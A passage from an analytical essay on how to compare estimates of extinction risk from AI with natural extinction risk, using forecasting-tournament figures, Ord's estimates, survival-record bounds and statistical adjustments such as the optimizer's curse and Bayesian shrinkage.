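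In *A Treatise on Probability*, published in the same year as Knight's book, the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence for it. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. The first and third coins have the same probability of heads but very different weights of evidence. In general, the more weight a belief has, the less a single new finding should move it.

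Weight can also affect choices. Suppose someone can win $100 by calling the next result correctly, and can pay to watch one result first. With the fair coin, watching doesn't improve their chances. In the third case, it raises their chance of winning from one-half to two-thirds, so it is worth up to about $17 if they care only about their average winnings.

The estimate of natural extinction risk has much more evidence behind it than the estimates of technological risk. When researchers moved the start of the human record from the Ethiopian fossils to the Moroccan ones, the upper limit on natural risk fell by a little over a third. The discovery was major, but its effect was modest because the record was already long. By contrast, the superforecasters' estimate rose about fourfold when they were merely asked to suppose that cheap human-level AI had arrived, and the public's estimate for AI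 changed far more when the institute asked the question differently.

However, an estimate that stays the same, as Ord's 1 in 10 for AI has, doesn't necessarily have much weight. Its weight depends on how far new evidence should change it, which may be much further than new evidence actually does.

Alexander is impatient with people who ask for "meta-probabilities", or probabilities that each probability is right, and says they aren't well defined outside toy examples. The table is a toy example, and its last row depends on the assumption that every chance of heads was equally likely at the start. There is no agreed way to make that kind of assumption about AI. But a forecaster can list the findings that would halve or double her estimate, and a reader would learn a good deal about the estimate's weight from that list.

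The third coin is also easier than the AI case in a way that Alexander doesn't mention. You can say 50% because someone has hidden which results count as heads, so you have no reason to favour either side. When the question is whether AI will kill everybody, nobody has hidden the labels, and the two answers are very different. Someone who knows nothing about the subject would get 33%, rather than the 50% Alexander says they should answer, if they divided the possibilities into AI killing everyone, some people or nobody, and treated those three as equally likely.

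Alexander thinks that people move away from 50% because they know more than they realise. They know, for example, that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new kind of nutcracker. That is sensible, but it only shows that the probability for AI should be somewhere below 50% and above the figure for the nutcracker. The coin example shows that a person can have a definite probability with very little evidence, but not that a little evidence is always enough to settle on one.

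### Party guests and dice

Besides his rule, Masrani had a mathematical argument. In his original essay he claims that there are infinitely many possible futures, because someone might spontaneously shout "1", or "2", or any other number. He then imagines an endless row of alternating white and black balls, half of which seem to be black. But the same balls can be reordered so that two black ones follow each white one, and then two-thirds seem to be black. He concludes that if the black balls are the futures in which humanity dies out, the probability of dying out is undefined.

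Several people answered that this proves too much. Daniel said it would also stop him from assigning probabilities to the number of guests at his Christmas party the next day, since his housemate might walk in and shout any number. In practice he can ignore everything except how many people come. He thought a longtermist could do the same, by asking only how many people will be alive at some date or in what year someone will build a certain kind of AI.

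The philosopher Elliott Thornley gave the example of a die. People could shout any number while it was in the air, but a 1 is obviously a better bet with a six-sided die than with a twenty-sided one. Another critic of longtermism objected that a die has only six results, while no one can list the possible futures. Thornley answered that a question about extinction has only two results, because humanity either dies out before 2100 or doesn't. This seems decisive for comparing natural and technological risk, because the survival calculation also divides all of history into those two groups.

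Thornley also asked whether it was better to bet that there would be at least 8 billion people the next year or at least 7 billion. Everyone should choose 7 billion, so he concluded that these probabilities can't be undefined. A commenter replied that this choice needs no probabilities, because any population above 8 billion is also above 7 billion. The commenter is right, which makes this example weaker than the one with the die.

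One commenter asked Masrani whether he meant that no probabilities could exist for an infinite set of futures, which is mathematically false, or that we have no way to choose the right ones. He said he meant the latter, and that data matter because they give a forecaster "something to be wrong about". His objection is therefore that we have no evidence for choosing probabilities about the distant future, not that the possible futures are infinite. A coin also has infinitely many possible biases, but people can estimate its bias from how it was made or how it has landed.

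Masrani's *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)* still defends the argument from infinity, and adds a second one from a puzzle called the Pasadena game. The game's expected payoff depends on the order in which you add up the possible winnings, so it has no definite value. If you think there is any chance of playing the game after you order a pizza, then ordering a pizza has no definite expected value either. This is a real problem for theories on which people should maximise expected value, but it doesn't affect whether one probability is larger than another, because a probability always lies between 0 and 1 and comparing two of them doesn't require adding up payoffs.

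To explain why dice and party guests differ from the far future, Masrani says that probabilities are tools. People give each side of a die a probability of 1 in 6 because it is useful, and they might choose other numbers if the die landed in sand. Nobody has to hold a probability for everything. Anyone may make an assumption, but they have to defend it as reasonable and useful, with either data or a physical theory. A party host has data, since he knows how many people he invited and how unreliable they are. For the long-term future of society, Masrani thinks there are no data and, because of Popper's argument, no possible theory.

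This position is better than his original rule and hard to reconcile with it. If people should judge probabilities by their usefulness, data are a good reason to trust a number, but a number without data could still be useful. Whether to compare it with a measured one would depend on the purpose of the comparison. Masrani's own example is also a problem for the rule because, as a commenter observed, even the careful estimates of what it costs to save a life from malaria include some subjective parts. Ord's figure for supervolcanoes also combines a measured eruption rate with a guess about how often such eruptions would be catastrophic, so someone who refused to mix the two kinds of number would have no figure for supervolcanoes.

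Only the objection's demand for a defence survives. Daniel, who disagreed with Masrani on nearly everything else, suggested that a critic pressing this demand would have to find a practical difference between predicting party guests and predicting the distant future. One possible difference is that almost everyone agrees on how to do the first, while agreement on how to do the second may be impossible. Extinction estimates differ in this way. The two priors for natural extinction gave answers only a factor of eight apart, and the ceiling limited both. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the tournament spanned a factor of nearly fifty, with no record to limit them.

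## What does dividing one figure by the other show?

Once people have turned a measured rate into a degree of belief, they can divide any other degree of belief by it. The answer depends mostly on which two figures they choose. The table below divides four estimates of the risk from AI by three figures for natural risk over a century. The 10% is Ord's. The 3% and 0.38% are the medians that AI experts and superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament. The 1 in 30 million is the median from members of the public whom the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds instead of a percentage. Two of the natural figures are upper limits inferred from past survival, set at the rate where that survival would have had a one-in-ten chance. The third is Ord's own estimate. In each cell the number for AI comes first.

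| Estimate for AI | Ceiling from our own species' record (1 in 870) | Ceiling from the genus *Homo* (1 in 8,700) | Ord's natural total (1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 10% | 87 to 1 | 870 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| AI experts, 3% | 26 to 1 | 260 to 1 | 300 to 1 |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 3.3 to 1 | 33 to 1 | 38 to 1 |
| Public, 1 in 30 million | 1 to 34,000 | 1 to 3,400 | 1 to 3,000 |

The thousandfold ratio that readers take from Ord's table is the highest of the twelve. In the lowest, the risk from AI is 34,000 times smaller than the upper bound on natural risk, so the highest and lowest ratios differ by a factor of about 34 million.

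Other published estimates would extend the table's range or fall within it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people are still quoting odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more for an AI catastrophe, and 20% would double every ratio in the top row. The bottom row comes from a single survey that had just reminded people how rarely lightning kills anyone, but another published estimate also reverses the ranking. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists an estimate by Fodor of 0.0005% by 2120, or 1 in 200,000. That gives 1 to 230 against the looser ceiling and 1 to 20 against Ord's natural total.

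### Mismatches inside the table

The 1 in 870 figure is an upper limit based on past survival, and the true natural risk may be far lower, so dividing 10% by 1 in 870 gives a minimum ratio. If AI really has a 10% chance of causing extinction this century, it is at least 87 times as likely as nature to do so, and possibly thousands of times as likely.

The same reasoning makes the bottom row nearly useless. A ratio of 1 to 34,000 means only that the public's figure for AI is 34,000 times lower than the highest natural risk the record allows. The record can't rule out a natural risk of 1 in 300 million a century, and if that were the true figure, AI would be ten times as dangerous as nature even on the public's estimate. An upper limit on natural risk can support the claim that AI is the greater risk, but showing that AI is the smaller one would require a best guess for natural risk.

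Earlier, the survival record gave two such guesses, about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 16,000 a century, depending on the prior. Ord's 10% is 200 times the first and 1,600 times the second. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 8 times the first and 61 times the second.

The figures also describe different outcomes. Ord's 10% covers every kind of existential catastrophe, while the ceilings cover only extinction. A like-for-like comparison would require knowing how much of the 10% is extinction. If it is half, the ratio to the looser ceiling drops from 87 to about 43, and if it is a twentieth, the ratio is about 4. Dividing the tournament's figures by the third column reverses the mismatch, because the tournament's 3% and 0.38% are for extinction, while Ord's 1 in 10,000 covers all existential catastrophes. A natural figure for extinction alone would be lower, which would raise those ratios.

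Only one ratio in the table, 1,000, compares two figures with the same author, period and definition. Even that ratio would fall to 500 if Ord's separate figure for ordinary pandemics were included, because it would double the natural risk.

The periods differ too. The tournament's participants forecast in 2022 for the 78 years to 2100, whereas Ord's century runs to 2120, as Hadshar notes. Over 78 years the looser ceiling becomes about 1 in 1,100. This small correction raises the experts' ratio from 26 to 33 and the superforecasters' from 3.3 to 4.2.

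The larger problem is that the superforecasters didn't expect the risk from AI to be spread evenly over time. They forecast extinction from AI and from natural causes other than disease for three dates each.

| By the end of | Extinction from AI | Extinction from natural causes other than disease | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.0004% | 1 to 4 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 0.0014% | 21 to 1 |
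| 2100 | 0.38% | 0.0043% | 88 to 1 |

Between the 2030 and 2100 forecasts, the natural figures grow almost exactly in proportion to the number of years, as expected if asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions occur at a steady rate. The AI figure grows 3,800-fold. In October 2022, the median superforecaster therefore thought nature was four times as dangerous as AI up to 2030, but AI was 88 times as dangerous as nature up to 2100. Superforecasters would probably give a higher AI figure for 2030 now, since they underestimated how fast AI would improve. The ratio would still depend on the end date, so a claim that AI is some number of times more dangerous than nature means little without that date.

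### How the weaker number sets the error

Suppose an estimate of AI risk could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, and an estimate of natural risk by a factor of 3. In powers of ten, those errors are 2 and about 0.48. If they are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, √(2² + 0.48²), or about 2.06. The ratio of the two estimates could then be wrong by a factor of about 114.

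Even if geologists and astronomers knew the natural risk exactly, the ratio could still be wrong by a factor of 100, because nearly all of its error comes from the AI estimate. In the table of ratios, changing the natural risk figure (moving along a row) changes the result by a factor of 11 or 12, while changing the AI estimate (moving down a column) changes it by a factor of three million, or 26 without the public's answers.

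Snyder-Beattie and colleagues end their paper on the survival bound by arguing that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, though they say this argument relies far more on speculation. Their main example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. They suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone. With Kennedy's lower odds, that gives a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction, which is more than four times their most cautious ceiling of 1 in 14,000 a year and more than 250 times their tightest.

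If one nuclear war in ten thousand would kill everyone, the resulting risk is 1 in 30,000, which is below the cautious ceiling. The conclusion therefore depends on a guess about the effects of a war that nobody has fought, however good the fossil evidence for the natural risk may be. The example also compares the most dangerous year of the Cold War with a yearly average over 200,000 years. Still, it shows that a technological risk above the natural ceiling is easy to imagine.

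The ratio can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. The same paper points out that a sufficiently low natural risk implies a higher relative risk from human causes, which is arithmetically correct. But if astronomers found tomorrow that no large comet or asteroid would come near us for a century, the ratio of AI risk to natural risk would rise even though the risk from AI had not changed.

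The AI estimate at which the two risks would be equal is harder to misread. With the looser ceiling on natural risk, it is 1 in 870, or 0.115% a century. Anyone who puts the risk of extinction from AI well above that can say AI is the greater danger without knowing the natural risk precisely. The threshold is 0.0115% with the genus ceiling and 0.01% with Ord's total for natural risk.

The experts' 3% is far above all three thresholds, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is not far above the first. Hadshar also gives separate medians for the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, about the same as the looser ceiling of 0.09% for the same 78 years. For that group, only a tighter bound on natural risk would put AI clearly ahead. The five experts in the top fifth of their group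 gave 0.24%, nearly three times the looser ceiling.

### Judgement against judgement

Masrani's rule was that people should compare subjective probabilities only with each other. In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, a letter in the same dispute, he goes further and uses Ord's 10% for AI as his example of a prediction that nobody can make. He also asks how we should choose the experts whose beliefs count, and why we should ignore theologians who study the end of the world. Someone who agrees with all of this will reject the AI figure whatever it is compared with. The tournament satisfies his milder rule about comparisons, because the same people judged both kinds of risk at about the same time.

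The table gives the superforecasters' median estimates, as Hadshar lists them. A catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people survive. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Share of catastrophes that end in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
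| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1 in 6 |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 1 in 560 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 1 in 12 |

The risks rank differently for catastrophe and for extinction. For catastrophe, nuclear war comes first and natural disease is slightly ahead of engineered disease. For extinction, AI is far ahead and natural disease comes last. The order changes because some catastrophes are judged much more likely than others to lead to extinction, as the last column shows. The superforecasters' figures imply that about one AI catastrophe in six would go on to kill nearly everyone, compared with one natural pandemic in 560. Most of the thousandfold gaps come from these shares, which are pure judgement. There has never been an AI catastrophe of this size. A few epidemics may have killed a tenth of humanity, but none has come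 close to killing everyone.

The ratio also depends on whether natural disease counts as a natural risk. If it does, the natural risk of catastrophe is 1.05%, and AI is only twice as dangerous. Baum's argument that air travel and crowded cities have changed what a germ can do might persuade someone to leave disease out, as Ord does. Natural risk is then 0.05%, and AI is 43 times as dangerous. The choice matters much less for extinction, where leaving disease out raises the ratio from 62 to 88, because the superforecasters thought a natural germ was very unlikely to kill everyone.

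Dividing one judged figure by another has an advantage over dividing a judged figure by a measured one. People in the tournament who gave high figures for one hazard tended to give high figures for the others, so a general inclination towards gloom or optimism partly cancels out. This is clearest in the public's answers, where the figure for AI fell 600,000-fold when the question changed from percentages to odds, but AI's share of the total barely moved. If you divided the public's AI figure by a measured natural rate instead, the ratio would also fall 600,000-fold.

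Some errors don't cancel when one figure is divided by the other. Someone who never gives a figure below 1% will say 1% for both AI and asteroids if they believe both risks are lower, so the ratio is 1 even if they think AI is much more dangerous. This habit pulls ratios towards 1, and it would affect the natural figures most, since they are the smallest.

The ratio of two medians also isn't the median of the participants' own ratios, and medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for the total. The five extinction figures in the table add up to 0.47%, but the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was 1%. The gap of 0.53 percentage points is larger than their figure for AI. Part of it could come from causes that the tournament didn't ask about, and part from participants rounding to 1% when asked for a total. The separate figures are too imprecise for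 the difference between a ratio of 62 and one of 88 to mean much.

### Who is judging

Masrani's question about choosing the experts matters more for disease than for AI, because the tournament's two groups disagreed so much about how engineered and natural germs compare. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation), Bridget Williams gives both groups' medians for three levels of severity.

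The superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered germ would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, and a 3.63% chance that a natural one would. The biology experts gave 10.25% and 8.14%, so both groups thought the two sources were about equally dangerous at this threshold. For a germ that kills more than 10%, the superforecasters gave a slightly lower chance to an engineered germ (0.8%) than to a natural one (1%), while the experts gave 3% and 0.85%. For extinction, the superforecasters rated an engineered germ about 6 times as likely a cause as a natural one, and the experts rated it 100 times as likely. Ord's estimates of 1 in 30 for engineered germs and 1 in 10,000 for natural ones give a ratio of 333 to 1, though they cover the wider category of existential catastrophe.

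The experts' ratios are weakly supported. Only seven biology experts answered the final survey, and the organisers had recruited some of the tournament's experts through groups that work on existential risk. Williams says they are unlikely to be representative of the field. These problems don't prove that the superforecasters are right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups did equally well overall on the questions that have resolved.

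Other forecasters rank the risks differently. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2023) summarises about 5,000 predictions on a similar set of questions. It puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 6.16% for AI, 1.52% for engineered germs and 0.62% for natural pandemics. Engineered germs are therefore more than twice as likely as natural pandemics to cause a catastrophe, whereas the superforecasters put them slightly behind. AI is about ten times as likely as natural pandemics to cause one, compared with twice as likely in the tournament. The summary gives no figure for near-extinction from natural pandemics, so that ratio can't be calculated. Its threshold for near-extinction is also much easier to reach, because losing 95% of humanity would leave some 400 million people alive, 80,000 times the tournament's limit of 5,000.

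Ord and the superforecasters roughly agree on the ratio of nuclear to natural extinction risk, but not on the ratio of AI to nuclear risk. Ord puts the risk from nuclear war at 10 times his natural total, and the superforecasters put it at 17 times theirs. Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' is only 5 times theirs. Hadshar's write-up is therefore only half right that both make the risk from AI about ten times the risk from nuclear war, and the risk from nuclear war about ten times the natural risk. If both ratios did match, despite the disagreement about the size of each risk, that would be a good reason to trust the ratios more than the figures themselves.

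A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found an even sharper disagreement. The superforecasters thought nuclear war seven times as likely as an engineered germ to cause extinction. Ord, who counts existential catastrophes, thinks nuclear war is about thirty times less likely than an engineered pandemic to cause one. Both ratios compare one judged risk with another, yet the two sources still disagree about which hazard is worse.

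### Are the judged natural figures a separate check?

The superforecasters' figure for extinction from natural causes other than disease works out to about 1 in 18,000 per century. That is within a factor of two of Ord's 1 in 10,000 and close to the 1 in 16,000 from one of the two priors, but this agreement is not necessarily independent confirmation.

The tournament participants' low figure for natural extinction is probably not an independent check on the survival bound. The bound appeared in 2019 and Ord's book in 2020, and the tournament began in June 2022, so anyone who looked for figures on natural extinction would have found both. The organisers' notes on AI also listed earlier estimates of that risk. Participants who read the bound and then gave a low figure were right to do so, but their agreement shows only that they found it convincing. Comparing their natural and technological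 figures is therefore not purely a comparison of judgements, because the natural figure rests partly on a measured record and the technological one doesn't.

The figures for natural disease are less settled than we might expect from a survival record. Because of worries about spreading dangerous ideas, the organisers kept the questions about catastrophe and extinction from germs out of the main tournament and asked them in surveys before and after it. Williams reports that both groups' medians for extinction from a natural germ fell about tenfold between the two surveys. The fall remains when only people who answered both surveys are counted, so dropouts don't explain it. No one discovered anything about natural pandemics in those few months that would justify so large a change.

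The superforecasters' figure for engineered germs also fell about tenfold, so their ratio of engineered to natural risk stayed roughly the same. The experts' figure for engineered germs rose slightly. Their ratio grew more than tenfold, mainly because they had lowered their estimate for natural germs. Their final median for natural germs was 0.01%, the same as the figure in Ord's book. With seven respondents who tend to choose round numbers, the match could easily be a coincidence.

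Estimating the risk of milder natural disasters also took a lot of judgement, even though there are historical cases to count. Forecasters estimated how often a disease has killed more than 1% of humanity within five years. Their teams' answers ranged from 0.1% to 0.5% a year, depending on the period they chose and how far they trusted records from distant centuries. The most common answers were 0.3% and 0.35%, which give a chance of 21% to 24% over 78 years. The superforecasters' median was 3.63%, about a sixth of that, mainly because they expected vaccines, antibiotics and surveillance to keep deaths down. That adjustment may be sensible, but it makes the final figure partly a matter of opinion.

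### Record against record

Masrani would presumably prefer a comparison in which both sides rest on data. That is hard to arrange because, as ÓhÉigeartaigh writes in the review article *Extinction of the human species*, human extinction would take events that have either been very improbable historically or never happened at all. Survival is the only thing we can count for both kinds of hazard.

The natural record is 200,000 years long, and by the same one-in-ten standard, the highest yearly risk compatible with it is 1 in 87,000. For technology, a reasonable starting point is 1945, when the first nuclear weapons exploded, which gives a record of 81 years. The highest yearly risk compatible with that record is about 2.8%, since 0.972^81 is almost exactly 0.1. At that rate, the chance of extinction over a century would be 94%.

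In yearly terms, the technological ceiling is therefore about 2,500 times as high as the natural one. Both come from the same method, which uses no expert opinion. Each ceiling is ln(10) divided by the length of its record, so the ln(10) cancels and the ratio is 200,000 divided by 81. It depends only on the lengths of the two records and uses no information about weapons, germs or computers.

If we use only the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 for nature, its ceiling is also 2.8% a year, and the ratio is exactly 1. Microwave ovens date from about the same time as nuclear weapons, so they have the same ceiling. They haven't killed everybody in about eighty years, but by this method alone we can't exclude a 2.8% yearly chance that they will. A four-year-old technology gets a ceiling of about 44% a year, and a one-year-old technology gets 90%, regardless of how dangerous it is.

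A short record always gives a high ceiling, so a high ceiling is not evidence that the risk is high. Surviving those 81 years is slight evidence that the risk is lower. If the yearly risk had been 2.8%, we would have had a 10% chance of surviving this long. The chance would have been 44% at 1% a year, about 92% at 0.1%, and 100% at no risk. Each year of survival is a little more probable at lower rates, so surviving can only lower a person's estimate.

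Surviving since 1945 doesn't lower estimates of technological extinction risk by much. Suppose someone in 1945 thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 1 in 100,000. Surviving until 2026 should reduce their confidence in the higher rate from 50% to about 31%, whereas surviving for 200,000 years would reduce it to effectively zero. An 81-year record is too short to bring very different starting estimates close together, so people's conclusions still depend mostly on what they believed about technology beforehand.

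The years since 1945 may also be a poor sample of the years ahead. The survival bound works for asteroids because the next century will probably look much like the last two thousand centuries. But for decades after 1945, nobody could edit a genome and no computer could hold a conversation, so we could learn little about the risk from AI in 2050 by averaging over the period since then, even if it were much longer.

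Milder disasters have a fuller record, and there the order is reversed, with natural disease ranking above biological weapons. Natural diseases have killed more than 1% of humanity within five years often enough for the forecasters to argue about the rate. The same forecasters usually found no attacks with biological weapons, except when counting attacks by states that killed at least 1,000 people. There they generally included Japan's use of such weapons against China during the Second World War. Williams cites that as the only twentieth-century case on this scale, and reports no suspected attack that killed 100,000 people.

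Judged by past deaths, natural disease is far more dangerous than any germ that people have released on purpose. This comparison uses data on both sides, not degrees of belief. But few people who worry about engineered pandemics would accept it, because they are worried about germs that nobody could make when those deaths occurred.

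## Should an unreliable estimate be marked down?

Any comparison that covers future AI or future germs has to use a judged figure. One compromise is to keep the figure but reduce it because it is unreliable. There are good statistical reasons for doing something like this, but sometimes doubt about an estimate should raise it.

### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

The decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied what happens when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest case, three options are all worth zero. Each estimate has a random error, as likely to be too high as too low, with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the errors are smaller than 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the person expects 0.85 and gets nothing. This happens even though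 none of the estimates is biased, because the highest estimate tends to be the one with the largest upward error. The average overshoot is about 1.5 with ten options and about 2 with thirty.

The same thing can happen with a list of hazards. Suppose five hazards each carry a true risk of 1 in 1,000, and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten. The highest estimate will typically be about 1 in 70. A journalist who collects many forecasts for a single hazard and quotes the most alarming one makes the same mistake.

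The overshoot shrinks when the options really differ. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the expected overshoot is 0.54. For options three standard deviations apart, it is only 0.07, and the person picks the best one 98% of the time. These figures come from *Correction to* *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixed a simulation error that had made the original paper's figures too low, including 0.22 for the first case.

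Ord's estimates for AI and for natural risks are three orders of magnitude apart. If the true risks differ by as much, and each estimate is accurate to a factor of ten, the curse hardly matters. If the estimates are accurate only to a factor of 100, the gap is 1.5 standard deviations and, by the corrected figures, the highest estimate will typically be about five times too high. The curse matters most for hazards with similar estimates, such as AI at 1 in 10 and engineered pandemics at 1 in 30.

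### Pulling an estimate towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the same for donors in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was arguing against people who multiplied several rough guesses together and treated the result as the value of a donation. Some of them held that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best, because any imaginable chance of success would outweigh everything else.

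Karnofsky compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second score more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66, the site's average, to each beer's real ones. By that method, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

Risk estimates have no review count, so Karnofsky uses a more general formula, which Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, worked out for him. The adjusted figure is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation, so an estimate with twice the prior's standard deviation gets a quarter of the prior's weight.

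For risks, it makes sense to apply this to powers of ten. Suppose that before seeing any estimate for AI, someone's prior centres on 1 in 10,000, or 10^(−4), give or take a factor of ten. They then meet an estimate of 10%, or 10^(−1), and think it is good only to a factor of 100. On this scale the prior has a standard deviation of 1 and the estimate has one of 2, so the new centre is

(−4 × 1 + −1 × 0.25) / 1.25 = −3.4

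and 10^(−3.4) is about 1 in 2,500. The table gives the result for estimates of different quality. The middle value, or median, is the one that the true risk is equally likely to be above or below.

| Quality of the 10% estimate | Middle value | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Good to a factor of 3 | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Good to a factor of 10 | 1 in 320 | 1.2% |
| Good to a factor of 100 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 300 |
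| No estimate, prior only | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 700 |

The averages are higher because high possible values of the risk raise an average much more than a median. If an estimate is good to a factor of 100, there is about a 1 in 6 chance that the true risk is above 0.31% and a 1 in 44 chance that it is above 2.4%.

Karnofsky concedes that the choice of prior is a judgement call. BeerAdvocate gives no reason for adding ten reviews instead of one or 100, and he believes its rankings changed dramatically when it altered the number. For a charity that treats intestinal worms, he can't say whether the right starting point is the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind. The same problem arises with AI, and the choice matters a great deal when the estimate is poor. If the 10% estimate is accurate only to a factor of 100, moving the centre of the prior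 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 raises the middle value from 1 in 2,500 to 1.6%. Moving the centre to one in a million instead lowers the middle value to 1 in 100,000.

The 1 in 10,000 I chose for the example is also Ord's total for natural risks. If someone starts with that figure for AI and adjusts toward a higher estimate, the starting point guarantees that AI's middle value won't fall below nature's, however unreliable the estimate is.

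Marking down an estimate can also count the prior twice. Karnofsky's adjustment suits a number that comes straight out of a formula, but a person's considered estimate should already include their prior. Superforecasters usually begin with how often similar things have happened, so pulling their 0.38% for AI back towards a base rate would apply the base rate a second time. A reader who thinks they chose the wrong base rate disagrees with them about AI, and shouldn't present that disagreement as a statistical correction.

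GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that shaky estimates deserve less weight even after this adjustment, and more hesitation before anyone acts on them. This argument is about how to act on a probability with little evidence behind it, and doesn't change the probability itself.

### When doubt raises an estimate

Before he wrote *The Precipice*, Ord studied very low estimates, where doubt has the opposite effect. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument's being sound. Then

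P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Hospitals get the dose wrong for 1% to 2% of the drugs they give, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. Smith and Winkler's simulation was also faulty.

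The test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an early essay by Scott Alexander, describes online commenters who put the chance at about 1 in 10^25 because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without harm. Giddings and Mangano, the physicists who investigated the danger, noticed a gap in this argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might move fast enough to pass straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might not. They answered this objection with a second argument, about white dwarf stars. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano later spoke of probabilities below 10^(−40).

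No human reasoning is reliable enough to justify a probability that low. Alexander points out that someone who is 99% sure an argument is sound can use it to cut a probability by a factor of 100 at most. In the published version of their paper, Ord and colleagues concluded that the collider's risks were larger than the official estimates.

This kind of doubt changes the natural estimate proportionally much more than the AI estimate. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the case for Ord's natural figure is flawed, perhaps because Baum is right about how fragile modern societies are, and that the risk would then be 1 in 100 a century. The natural estimate doubles, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5,000. The same doubt lowers the AI estimate only from 10% to 9.9%, so the ratio of AI risk to natural risk falls by about half. Ord and colleagues add that a second, independent argument reduces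 this doubt. Several partly independent arguments support the natural estimate, based on the survival record, the lifespans of other species and the frequency of past catastrophes, so 1 in 100 may overstate the chance that it is flawed.

Alexander also explains that doubt about an argument should move you back towards your prior, meaning what you believed before you heard the argument. If an election model gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion, the possibility of a bug should move your estimate back towards 50%. But if Bob has one ticket in a lottery with a billion players, the possibility of a rigged draw doesn't raise his chances, since nobody has more reason to rig it for him than for anyone else. Karnofsky's formula works the same way, so doubt lowers the 10% for AI only for someone whose prior was below 10%.

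### How much credence does a frightening model deserve?

The argument from doubt is a problem for people who think the risk from AI is tiny. Suppose someone gives 10% credence to a model on which AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and believes the chance is one in a million if that model is wrong. Their overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.000001, or about 1%, and almost all of it comes from the model they doubt. To get below 1 in 10,000, they would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the model is wrong.

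The weak point is the 10% credence, which is itself a guess and may come from false humility, like Ed's 5% for Yellowstone. titotal gives a more serious example. Technology that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, and a forum post called it overconfident to put the chance of such misuse below 1 in 10,000 this century. titotal answers that fewer than one person in 10,000 would want to do it, that anyone who did would need dozens or hundreds of willing colleagues, and that it is harder to hit the Earth than to miss it. A figure below 1 in 10,000 follows from these facts, so giving it isn't arrogant.

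Modest-sounding credences can also add up to a high total risk. Someone who gave 10% credence to each of a hundred unrelated models of doom, each implying a 10% risk, would have to accept a 63% chance that at least one of the disasters happens. So a credence in any one model has to rest on something specific to that model. For AI, the best evidence of this kind is the observations that support particular steps of Carlsmith's chain, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

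Much of the disagreement is about how plausible a risk of 10% was before anyone made an estimate. Under the prior in the worked example, the chance that the risk is that high is only about 1 in 740, while the person with the frightening model puts that chance at 1 in 10. Karnofsky's formula can't show which is right, because it assumes a bell-shaped prior in which extreme values are very improbable.

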